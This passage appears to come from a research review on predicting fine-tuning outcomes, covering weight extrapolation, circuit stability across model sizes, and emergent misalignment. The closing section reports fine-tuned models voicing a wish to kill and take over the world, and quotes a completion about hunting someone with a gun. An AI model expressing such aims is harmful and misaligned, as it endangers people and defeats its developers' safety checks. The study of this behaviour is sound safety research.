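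Wei and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and compared the final scores with RELEX's predictions.

| Model | Before training | Full run | RELEX | Share of steps used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 20% |

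When the team added five harder sets of problems, the predicted models' average scores were also about the same as the trained models', at 30.0% against 28.4%, 43.0% against 42.3%, and 46.2% against 47.1%.

Much of the improvement in MATH scores came early, which made the final scores easier to match. RELEX's prediction for step 100 already gave the smallest model a score of 67.8%, with 84% of the full run's gain. Wang and colleagues' method, which extends a line through two checkpoints, scored 70.4%, 82.8% and 87.2% on the three models. RELEX scored higher on all three, but only slightly higher on the largest. More flexible curves did not reliably help. A cubic curve fitted to the same 75 steps gave a model that solved almost no problems by step 300.

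An earlier method needed a longer pilot. Cai and colleagues predicted the outcome of a run on Qwen3-8B-Base and reached an average on six tests of 46.5% from the first 10% of the run and 53.3% from the first 40%, compared with 53.4% for the full run. Their RL algorithm and tests differed from those used with RELEX, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from RELEX itself.

### Where the forecasts fail

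A small error in the slope grows with every step of the extrapolation. When Wang and colleagues extended the line through steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at a predicted step of about 900 and then fell. RELEX can fail much more severely. Its prediction for step 400, made from a 50-step pilot of Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 86.2% on MATH, but its prediction for step 1,000 scored 22.7%, far below the untrained model.

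A longer pilot doesn't always prevent this. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the prediction for step 1,000 scored 78.3% from a 50-step pilot but only 50.9% from a 125-step pilot. Pilot length mattered less at step 500, where the best and worst results for any model differed by at most 3 points. Wei and colleagues recommend testing pilot lengths for each model family, which requires some knowledge of how a longer run turns out.

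Wang and colleagues reduce the error by returning to real training at intervals. In one schedule, they repeatedly train for 20 real steps to measure the direction, then move the weights ahead by the equivalent of 100 steps. Each return to real training uses the model's current rewards, so it can correct the direction before the error becomes large. With 180 real steps, this schedule exceeded 38% on AIME 2024, which normal training took 1,100 steps to reach. For a target of 40%, a schedule that alternated 100 real and 100 predicted steps needed 900 real steps, only 1.6 times fewer than normal training. These schedules speed up training, but they don't forecast its result from a pilot, because real training continues until the end.

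Straight-line forecasts also miss late breakdowns. In entropy collapse, a model's output becomes so predictable that its answers to a problem are nearly all alike, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Wang and colleagues found that weights stop following straight lines around this point. They don't know whether the collapse causes this change or comes after it. If the change comes first, developers could use it as a warning.

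In another test, they extrapolated the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens instead of its weights. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 44.6%, from 41.9% with normal training, perhaps because the extrapolation continued the earlier improvement and avoided the late decline. The method is therefore useful for getting a better model, but it was wrong as a forecast, because a developer who relied on it would not have expected the real run's decline.

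Some parts of a model fit the line less well than others. Wang and colleagues found high $R^2$ in both attention and MLP layers, but consistently low $R^2$ in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals between the other layers. The first layer's activations also changed less regularly. Cai and colleagues instead measured how well the main direction of each matrix's update fitted the model's accuracy, and found a worse fit for attention than for the MLPs in the middle and upper layers. Forecasts of circuits made mostly of attention heads may therefore be less reliable than the test scores suggest.

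The tests also cover a limited range of tasks. RELEX's evidence comes from GRPO on mathematics in three Qwen models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast only test scores by fitting curves to the early part of RLVR runs. The reliability of these forecasts varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

### From predicted weights to circuits

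Extrapolated weights make a complete model, so researchers can search it for circuits directly instead of extrapolating attribution scores, as the study of the 1% pilot did. This could avoid short pilots' bias towards predicting reuse, because the predicted weights are much farther from the original ones than the pilot's are. But the predicted model's circuits may differ from those of the full run.

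Wei and colleagues compared the predicted and actual weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using the same 75-step pilot that matched the full run's MATH score. Between steps 100 and 500, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weight changes fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and the predicted change went from 1.26 to 2.70 times as large as the actual one.

Together these averages suggest why the scores could still match. Along the direction of the real change, the prediction moved about $0.35\times2.70\approx0.95$ times the correct distance. It also moved sideways by about

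$$2.70\times\sqrt{1-0.35^2}\approx2.5$$

times the size of the entire real change. In plain distance, the original model was therefore closer to the finished one than the prediction was. The sideways movement apparently did little harm to MATH scores at step 500, but it could have altered circuits that those scores don't measure. A cosine of 0.35 is still far above chance for matrices with millions of weights. How poor it is depends partly on how closely two full runs with different seeds would agree.

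Work on finished RLVR models shows that models with similar mathematical ability can differ in other ways. Cai and colleagues split each matrix's total update into simple components, kept only the largest, and scaled it up to the size of the whole update. This recovered an average of 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, did the same and tested the resulting models on instruction following, general knowledge and safety. In the four models trained by RLVR alone, 15 of 16 scores fell, typically by 3 to 4 points. The discarded components may have protected these abilities, or enlarging the remaining one may have damaged them. RELEX simplifies a matrix's history instead of its final update, so it may not have the same side effects.

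Circuits can also change irregularly while most weights move steadily. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, searched for circuits every 100 steps during training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the models on which RELEX worked. Under GRPO, attention heads repeatedly entered and left the circuit, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. Under SFT, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, and most of the new heads remained until the end. RLVR therefore had less stable circuits than SFT here, even though its weights follow straighter paths.

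A cutoff could explain part of this. Park and colleagues included only the highest-ranked connections, so a small change in effect could move a head in or out of a circuit. Noise in each update could then move heads in and out repeatedly, even though it contributes little to the long-term direction. Their method also compared the openings of answers by the trained and original models, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", so the resulting circuits may reflect how a model begins its reasoning more than how it calculates.

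They also found a late change in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO brought many more heads into the circuit after step 500. A pilot that ended before then would have missed these heads, and a line fitted to the pilot's weights might have missed them too.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found more stability when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The circuit contained 69.8% of the original circuit's heads after one epoch of reinforcement learning and 72.5% after two. With SFT, the figures were 63.5% and 59.0%. A one-epoch pilot would have given a good estimate of the share of original heads remaining after two epochs of reinforcement learning, but not necessarily of which heads they were.

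These percentages are less impressive when compared with chance, because the circuits were very large. The original circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads, so a random set of the same size would contain about 52% of the circuit's heads. In the study's overall comparison, the SFT circuit kept 52% of the original circuit's heads, compared with 46% expected for a random set of its size. The reinforcement learning circuit kept 68%, compared with 51% expected by chance.

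Reinforcement learning might also change which circuit a model uses for a problem while leaving the circuits themselves intact. Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen3-14B-Base's answers by solution method. RLVR reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that it mostly favoured some existing methods over others. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may be new, but a method that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. In a circuit search on one question, a switch between two methods the model already had could look like the replacement of a circuit.

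No published study appears to have compared the circuits of an extrapolated checkpoint with those of the trained checkpoint it predicts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites related studies that compare circuits or features, but in models produced by actual training. The comparison would take fairly little compute, because Wei and colleagues saved a checkpoint at every step of their runs. Researchers could apply one circuit search to the original model, the pilot at step 75, the RELEX prediction for step 500 and the real model at step 500. Repeating the search on the real model would show how much agreement to expect from a perfect forecast. RELEX would be useful for predicting circuits if its circuit were closer to the real one than both the original model's and the pilot's were.

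## Circuits for the same task in small and large models

A small-model pilot can forecast the mechanism of a full run only if models of different sizes do the task in similar ways. One recent study tests this fairly directly by fine-tuning two sizes of the same model on the same data and comparing their circuits. Most other evidence on model size comes from pretrained models, so it shows how similar small and large models are before fine-tuning, but not whether fine-tuning changes them in the same way.

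### Two sizes fine-tuned on the same text

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied a bias in which language models continue sentences about "we" more positively than matching sentences about "they". They scored each prompt by adding up the probabilities of positive next words and subtracting those of negative ones. They then used edge attribution patching to rank connections by their effect on this score, and treated the top 300 for each kind of prompt as its circuit. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on the complete works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the bias, and repeated the search.

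In GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), 92% of the "we" circuit and 88% of the "they" circuit stayed in the top 300. In GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), only 10% of the "they" circuit did. A developer who used the small model as a pilot would have expected nearly all of the circuit to remain. Parameter count can't be the only cause of the difference, though, because Llama-2 7B kept 2% of its "we" circuit, while Llama-3 8B, which is nearly the same size, kept about half.

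The type of fine-tuning also mattered. When Prama and colleagues used SFT and DPO to reduce the bias, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of each circuit. GPT-2 Large also kept both circuits relatively well, though a third list, which combined the two kinds of prompt, changed substantially. Here the small model would have been a reasonable guide to the two separate circuits in the large one.

The fixed cut-off may exaggerate the difference between sizes. The top 300 connections are 0.9% of the candidates in GPT-2 Small but only 0.04% in GPT-2 Large. The larger model has many more candidates for each place in the top 300, so small changes in their effects can alter more of the list. Circuit searches also give different results when repeated on an unchanged model. A second search of GPT-2 Large before fine-tuning would have shown how much of the 90% turnover came from training.

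It is also unclear how much of the behaviour these connections explain. With only the top 30 connections active, the score on "they" prompts differed from the full model's by 69% in GPT-2 Small and 76% in GPT-2 Large. The overlap figures come from comparing lists of connections, so even the 10% overlap is compatible with an unchanged algorithm. Prama and colleagues warn against treating differences among their four models as a scaling law.

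Wang and colleagues found more agreement across sizes. They fine-tuned models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters on addition and subtraction and saw the same convergence as in Pythia-1.4B. Connections again changed more than components. A pilot on Pythia-1.4B would have forecast both patterns correctly, even though the models come from different families. But these patterns describe the course of training in general terms and don't identify the final circuit.

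### The same steps in Pythia models of different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison within a model family, though it covers only pretraining. Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models, which all train on the same data, through 300 billion tokens. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they measured only performance.

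The study used four simple tasks. The first two were indirect object identification (IOI) and subject-verb agreement. In the third, the model chooses a pronoun to match a name. In the fourth, Greater-Than, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

To find the circuits, they used a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the altered and original inputs. This reduces the error from treating the network as linear. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that on its own reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

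Models of different sizes learned the tasks after training on similar amounts of text. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and Greater-Than performance improved immediately afterwards. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. On IOI, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

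To compare algorithms, Tigges and colleagues worked out how Pythia-160M does IOI at the end of training. Induction heads detect the repeated name, and copy suppression heads help at the end by lowering its score. Otherwise the steps match those in GPT-2 Small. For each step, the team used path patching to calculate

$$\frac{\text{effect of disabling the heads assigned to the step}}{\text{effect of disabling all heads that could affect the same target}}.$$

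For S-inhibition heads, for example, the denominator includes every earlier head that could influence the name movers. The ratios were generally above 50% in all models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed.

This is good evidence that the main steps of IOI are the same across an 18-fold range of sizes. But a ratio of 50% allows for other routes, so a larger model could have an additional mechanism and still pass the test. The team applied the test only to IOI and expects that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may behave differently.

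The components were much less consistent. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its IOI circuit, while the larger models did. The roles of its heads also changed during training. One head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion, without a lasting loss of performance. Researchers running a pilot on the small model could therefore have predicted that name movers would do the last step in the larger models, but not which heads would be name movers.

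Larger Pythia models generally had more stable circuits from one checkpoint to the next, the opposite of what Prama and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but a developer can't assume that a circuit that is stable during pretraining will remain stable during fine-tuning.

### Circuits grow, but not in proportion to the model

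Tigges and colleagues found that larger models' circuits had more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.90 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and agreement, and 0.60 for pronouns. These figures come from very few models. If Tigges and colleagues used all six Pythia sizes in the range, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for Greater-Than does.

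Makou and colleagues measured circuit size as a share of the model's connections and found the reverse trend. On their copying task, the circuit made up 29–32% of Pythia-70M but only 2.5–3.2% of Pythia-1.4B. The two findings are compatible because the number of possible connections grows very quickly with model size. Pythia-70M has 6 layers of 8 attention heads, and Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16. If each head has separate incoming connections for its queries, keys and values, the models have about 3,600 and 231,000 connections respectively, and the circuits would contain roughly 1,100 and 6,000–7,000 of them.

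A developer who applied the small model's percentage to the full model would predict a circuit about ten times too large, and one who assumed the same number of connections would predict a circuit about a sixth of the actual size. Measuring at least two small models would give a better estimate if the trend continued up to the full model's size.

### A circuit from GPT-2 Small as a guide to GPT-2 Medium

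In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used a small model's circuit to fix errors in a larger one. They first repeated the original IOI analysis in GPT-2 Medium and found all the types of head known from GPT-2 Small. They then tested a task in which the prompt describes, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

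The circuit for the colour task shared 25 of 32 heads with GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit. The main difference was in the inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the repeated name in IOI. In the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours and gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would do better if these heads attended only to the wrong answers.

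They forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, as expected, since that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. This result is more informative because the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit implied they would.

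The intervention requires knowing which colours are wrong, so it tests the explanation but isn't a practical way to improve the model. It shows that the roles and relationships found in GPT-2 Small were accurate enough to predict what would happen in GPT-2 Medium. Merullo and colleagues located the heads by searching the larger model, not from the small one, and a developer can't do that search before the full run.

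The role of negative mover heads also changed with size. In GPT-2 Small, they attend to all the names and make the right answer less likely. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative mover head attends only to the repeated name, and it contributes more to the right answer than any other head. An analyst extrapolating from GPT-2 Small would have wrongly predicted that disabling this head would help.

### Carrying directions from a small model to a large one

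Another approach is to translate between the models' internal representations without matching individual heads. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that models with similar training data and the same tokenizer represent text in almost the same way, up to an affine map. If $h_S(x)$ and $h_L(x)$ are the small and large models' activations on input $x$, at a similar relative depth, the hypothesis is

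$$h_L(x)\approx A\,h_S(x)+p,$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $p$ a fixed vector. They fitted $A$ and $p$ by running Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B on the same text, about ten million tokens for the pretrained models.

They tested the map with steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the activations while the model writes can change behaviours such as refusal. Vectors carried over from the 2B model by the map affected refusal in the 9B model about as much as the 9B model's own vectors. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the two kinds of vector also had highly correlated effects.

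Their method has one odd feature. They map a steering vector $v$ to $Av+p$, but the offset should cancel when the vector is a difference between activations:

$$(Ah_1+p)-(Ah_2+p)=A(h_1-h_2).$$

Steering with $p$ alone would show whether the offset contributes to the effect. Bello and colleagues cite concurrent work that found mixed or negative results with affine maps, so how well the method works may depend on the models and the data used to fit the map.

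They suggest using such a map to forecast the effect of fine-tuning. A developer would fine-tune the small model, measure how its activations changed, and apply $A$ to estimate the change in the large model. They have not tested this. The method would require the map fitted on the two pretrained models to remain accurate after fine-tuning, which may change the models in different ways.

Activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B, so the mapped changes can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. The forecast would miss any change in the remaining 1,280. Even a perfect forecast of activations would not identify a circuit, because several sets of heads could produce the same change.

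### A possible break between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports much less continuity within a model family. The study compares Pythia with Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. For each task, Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, always choosing the most damaging, and counted how many removals it took to cut performance by 80%. The induction task requires the model to continue a repeated random sequence, and factual recall uses prompts such as "The capital of France is".

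| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall figures use facts that every model in the family could recall. Venkatesh concludes that a circuit's concentration depends more on the type of attention than on the number of parameters.

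The Qwen2.5 models also differed from one another. Removing all attention heads in the first layer (layer 0) reduced factual accuracy by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. The most important head for recall was in layer 4 of the smallest model and layer 0 of the other two. For IOI, the most important head moved from layer 23, the last layer of the 0.5B model, to layer 0. Venkatesh calls this change a phase transition. If that is right, the 0.5B model would be a poor pilot for the 7B model, but the 1.5B model might be a good one.

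The evidence for a critical size is weak. The study tested only one model below the supposed transition and two above it, so the 0.5B model could simply be unusual. The text also says that breaking factual recall in the 0.5B model took eight removals, but the results table says one. If the table is correct, the number of removals shows no transition, and the claim depends on the change of layer.

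The first-layer bottleneck may not be specific to recalling facts. Early heads do general processing that many tasks need, so removing them can disable a model without revealing anything about its factual recall circuit. Venkatesh's controls removed heads in other layers, which can't rule this out. A better control would remove the same first-layer heads and test the model on unrelated text.

The comparison between families has a similar counting problem. In Qwen2.5, six or seven query heads share each set of values. If a removal sets those shared values to zero, as the study's description suggests, six removals can disable 36 to 42 query heads, more than the 22 to 28 heads removed from the larger Pythia models in the induction task. The concentration could therefore reflect the size of the unit removed more than how the model does the task.

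The count also depends heavily on the test examples. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the shared facts but only 4 on the larger set of facts it knew. On IOI, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names was 0.41 in Pythia-1.4B before any heads were removed, compared with about 3.6 in GPT-2 Small in earlier work. When the gap starts that small, a small disturbance is enough to remove 80% of it.

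Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and the factual prompts had different formats. Isolating the effect of attention type would require training otherwise identical models with and without shared keys and values. The safer conclusion for a developer is that a pilot should use the same attention design as the full model, and that one small model can't rule out a change at an intermediate size.

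Other evidence also suggests that some circuits appear only above a certain size. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced the internal features that Qwen-3 models use to write, manage and read an external memory. Two memory programs relied on a shared cluster of features, which was present from 4 billion parameters upwards, but the circuits were absent at 0.6 billion. A pilot on a model that small could not have shown how the larger ones use the cluster.

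### Different families at about the same size

Comparing circuits in models of the same size gives a sense of what matters besides parameter count. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the three models from the earlier study of induction heads. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, disabled each group, and measured the change in accuracy. On IOI, the changes in percentage points were as follows.

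| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The largest drop in accuracy came from disabling a different group of heads in each model. Random heads from the same layers had much smaller effects than the S-inhibition heads in OLMo 1B and the name movers in OLMoE. On Greater-Than, all three models were 99.6% accurate, but disabling five task-related heads lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo.

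Xu also tested the models on continuing sequences such as days of the week and on remembering which person lives in which city. Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group of heads with a similar effect. This seems slightly overstated, because previous-token heads were the most important group in both OLMo and OLMoE on the city task, and disabling them lowered performance by 32 and 38 points.

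The differences in IOI may also be smaller than they look. Before any intervention, OLMoE's accuracy was 58.6% because it often predicted a word that wasn't a name. It still ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.6% of the time. Accuracy therefore partly measures whether the model produces a name at all. When Xu disabled OLMoE's S-inhibition heads, accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore matter in all three models, as expected from the original IOI algorithm.

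A difference in methods may explain why the Pythia result seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy suppression heads accounted for most of the final step. Path patching isolates a head's contribution along one route, while disabling the head also lets other heads compensate, as they did for the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Previous-token heads also supply information that induction heads need, so their importance in Pythia could reflect an early step of the same algorithm.

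Xu reports that, on the study's own prompts, GPT-2 Small preferred the right name only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in the original study. Xu chose words that were single tokens in the other three models. GPT-2 may split some of them, and this could explain part of the difference. The result doesn't invalidate the comparison between the three larger models, but it shows how strongly performance on an apparently simple task can depend on wording and tokenization.

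Despite these reservations, the study is a good reason not to choose a pilot model by parameter count alone, because a model of the right size from another family may use the same general steps but depend on them to very different degrees.

### Why width might make little difference

There is a theoretical reason to expect some agreement within a family. Suppose a layer has width $N$, and one unit in the next layer adds up its inputs:

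$$h_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ij}x_j.$$

Before training, the weights are random and the terms partly cancel, so the sum is about $\sqrt N$ times the size of one term. Starting weights of size $1/\sqrt N$ therefore keep $h_i$ at the same scale in networks of every width. During training, the weight changes line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling:

$$\Delta h_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Delta W_{ij}x_j\;\propto\;N\eta.$$

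Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which is roughly how far Adam moves each weight in one step. At the same learning rate, a wider network's activations change more at every step. Making $\eta$ proportional to $1/N$ removes this difference. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this reasoning to the whole network so that features change at a similar pace at any width.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image networks and transformers of several widths with μP and compared them throughout training. Wide enough networks had almost identical loss curves early in training and made similar predictions on individual examples. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, attention patterns became more alike as width increased.

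They compared internal features by measuring how similar a layer's activations were for each pair of inputs. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, this similarity is

$$K(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(x').$$

Reordering the units doesn't change $K$, so two networks can agree perfectly on this measure even if different units perform the task. This fits the results from Pythia, where models of different sizes shared types of head and an algorithm, but their components didn't match one to one.

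The width a network needed to behave like much wider ones depended on the task. On a large set of small images, a width of 128 was enough for a full pass through the data. Transformers needed widths of around 4,000 for one pass through the Wikipedia text. On the harder tasks, the narrower networks gradually diverged from the wider ones as training continued, so a small pilot that matches the large model early on may still differ from it later.

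Running several small pilots would not fully solve this. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of networks trained with different seeds, which removes much of the random variation between them, but a group of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. Narrow networks therefore have a systematic error as well as more noise, and averaging reduces only the noise.

Fine-tuning often makes several passes through a small dataset, and this repetition creates another difficulty. When Vyas and colleagues repeated their training images, performance on the training set still differed even between very wide networks. Performance on new images did converge as width increased, unless half of the training labels were wrong. The results of a pilot on a small or noisy dataset could therefore depend more on model size than the theory suggests.

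The theory also leaves out most of what changes between real models in a family. Vyas and colleagues kept the number of attention heads fixed and made each head wider, and their main argument does not cover depth. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, while Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 32. The larger model can compute in more steps and divide work among more heads, so it has room for a different circuit. The results also apply specifically to μP. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency with other common ways of setting the initial weights and learning rates.

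They also compared networks after the same amount of training, and caution that their results may not hold if larger models train for longer. The best small model for a pilot would therefore have the same depth, number of heads, pretraining data and schedule as the large one, and differ only in width. Developers would usually have to pretrain such a model themselves, which could cost far more than the fine-tuning run they want to forecast.

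## Emergent misalignment from 4 to 671 billion parameters

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model is trained on a narrow, flawed task and then misbehaves on unrelated questions. It depends on model size, training length and seed, so it tests both kinds of pilot. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world. Most of the evidence on model size and training length concerns the behaviour of fine-tuned models, and only a few studies have looked for the components responsible.

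### One experiment on 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code in batches of 128, which took about 40 steps. As a control, they trained another copy of each model on secure code. They used two seeds for every open model except one, which has results for a single seed.

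The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned).

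Schreiber and Goldstein define the effect as the gap between the average scores of the two copies:

$$\Delta=\bar s_{\text{secure}}-\bar s_{\text{insecure}}.$$

A run shows emergent misalignment if $\Delta$ is positive and statistically significant. The control is necessary because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. With this control, though, a model can get worse without counting as misaligned if fine-tuning on secure code harms it just as much. Five open models showed the effect in at least one run (asterisks mark significant gaps).

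| Model | Parameters | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were affected with both seeds. GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38.

For three of these five models, whether the gap was significant depended on the seed. The significance cut-off exaggerates the disagreement between seeds, however. Llama-3.1-70B's first run only just missed significance (p = 0.051). DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's first run had a larger gap than either Qwen3-235B run, but its scores were too noisy for the gap to be significant.

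Across all 13 models, the correlation between parameter count and the average gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein say the models above 200 billion parameters drive this result. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the gaps they report give a correlation of about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The evidence therefore fits a threshold around 200 billion parameters at least as well as a steady increase.

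That threshold also depends on whether one counts all of a model's parameters or only those it uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models that use about 37 billion and 22 billion parameters per token, respectively, while Llama-3.1-70B uses all 70 billion. By the second count, the two consistently affected models are smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, which was affected with only one seed. GPT-4o's rank is also uncertain because its size, 200 billion, is a third-party estimate.

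### A pilot of 8 steps

Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated checkpoints throughout training to see whether stopping early would prevent the effect. Their results can also serve as a test of short pilots. For each of the seven affected runs, they report the last checkpoint without a significant gap and how much of its final skill at writing insecure code the model had acquired by then.

| Run | Last checkpoint without a significant gap | Task learned |
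|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | Step 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | Step 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | Step 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | Step 36 | 98.5% |

A pilot that stopped after 8 of the 40 steps would have found no significant misalignment in either DeepSeek-V3.1 run, although these runs ended with the largest gaps in the study. It would probably have missed the other five cases too, but the table isn't proof of this, because Schreiber and Goldstein searched backwards from the end of training and stopped at the first checkpoint without a significant gap. An earlier checkpoint, including step 8, could have had a significant gap that later disappeared.

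If the pilot missed all seven and raised no false alarms, it would have predicted 16 of the 23 runs correctly, or 70%. Always predicting "no misalignment" would have scored the same without any training.

The developer could not have told from performance on the coding task that the pilot was too short. By step 8, the two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs had learned 93% and 100% of the task. A larger test might not have helped much either, at least with seed 100, where the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then rose steeply.

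Longer pilots would have detected the effect in more runs. The gap was significant in at least three of the seven runs at step 20 and in at least five at step 32. A pilot of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would have needed nearly the whole schedule to detect it. The two Qwen3-235B runs became misaligned at different times, so a 16-step pilot could have detected the effect with one seed and missed it with the other.

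A pilot at a reduced learning rate would have been misleading in the same way. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained it again at 3% of the default rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, while the gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56. The very short pilot on Mistral-7B described earlier used an even lower rate, 1% of normal.

A short pilot can be more informative if the model is tested with system prompts that encourage bad behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their early-stopped models this way. With three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the secure-code model's 21–27%. The early-stopped model already had the tendency, although ordinary prompts didn't reveal it. The warning would have been much weaker for DeepSeek-V3.1,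 where an "evil" prompt produced 45% misaligned answers at the early stop, compared with 36% for the secure-code model and 74% after full training.

### A pilot on a model below 30 billion parameters

Four of the open models have fewer than 30 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B. None of their seven runs showed the effect. A developer who used these runs to predict the larger model in each family would have been right about GPT-OSS-120B, wrong about Qwen3-235B, and right about Llama-3.1-70B for only one of the two seeds. The DeepSeek family showed the largest effect, but the study includes no small DeepSeek model to test as a pilot.

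A 30-billion-parameter pilot would not have reliably predicted the result for Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-30B-Instruct showed no emergent misalignment with either seed, and Qwen3-30B-Base showed it with one of two seeds.

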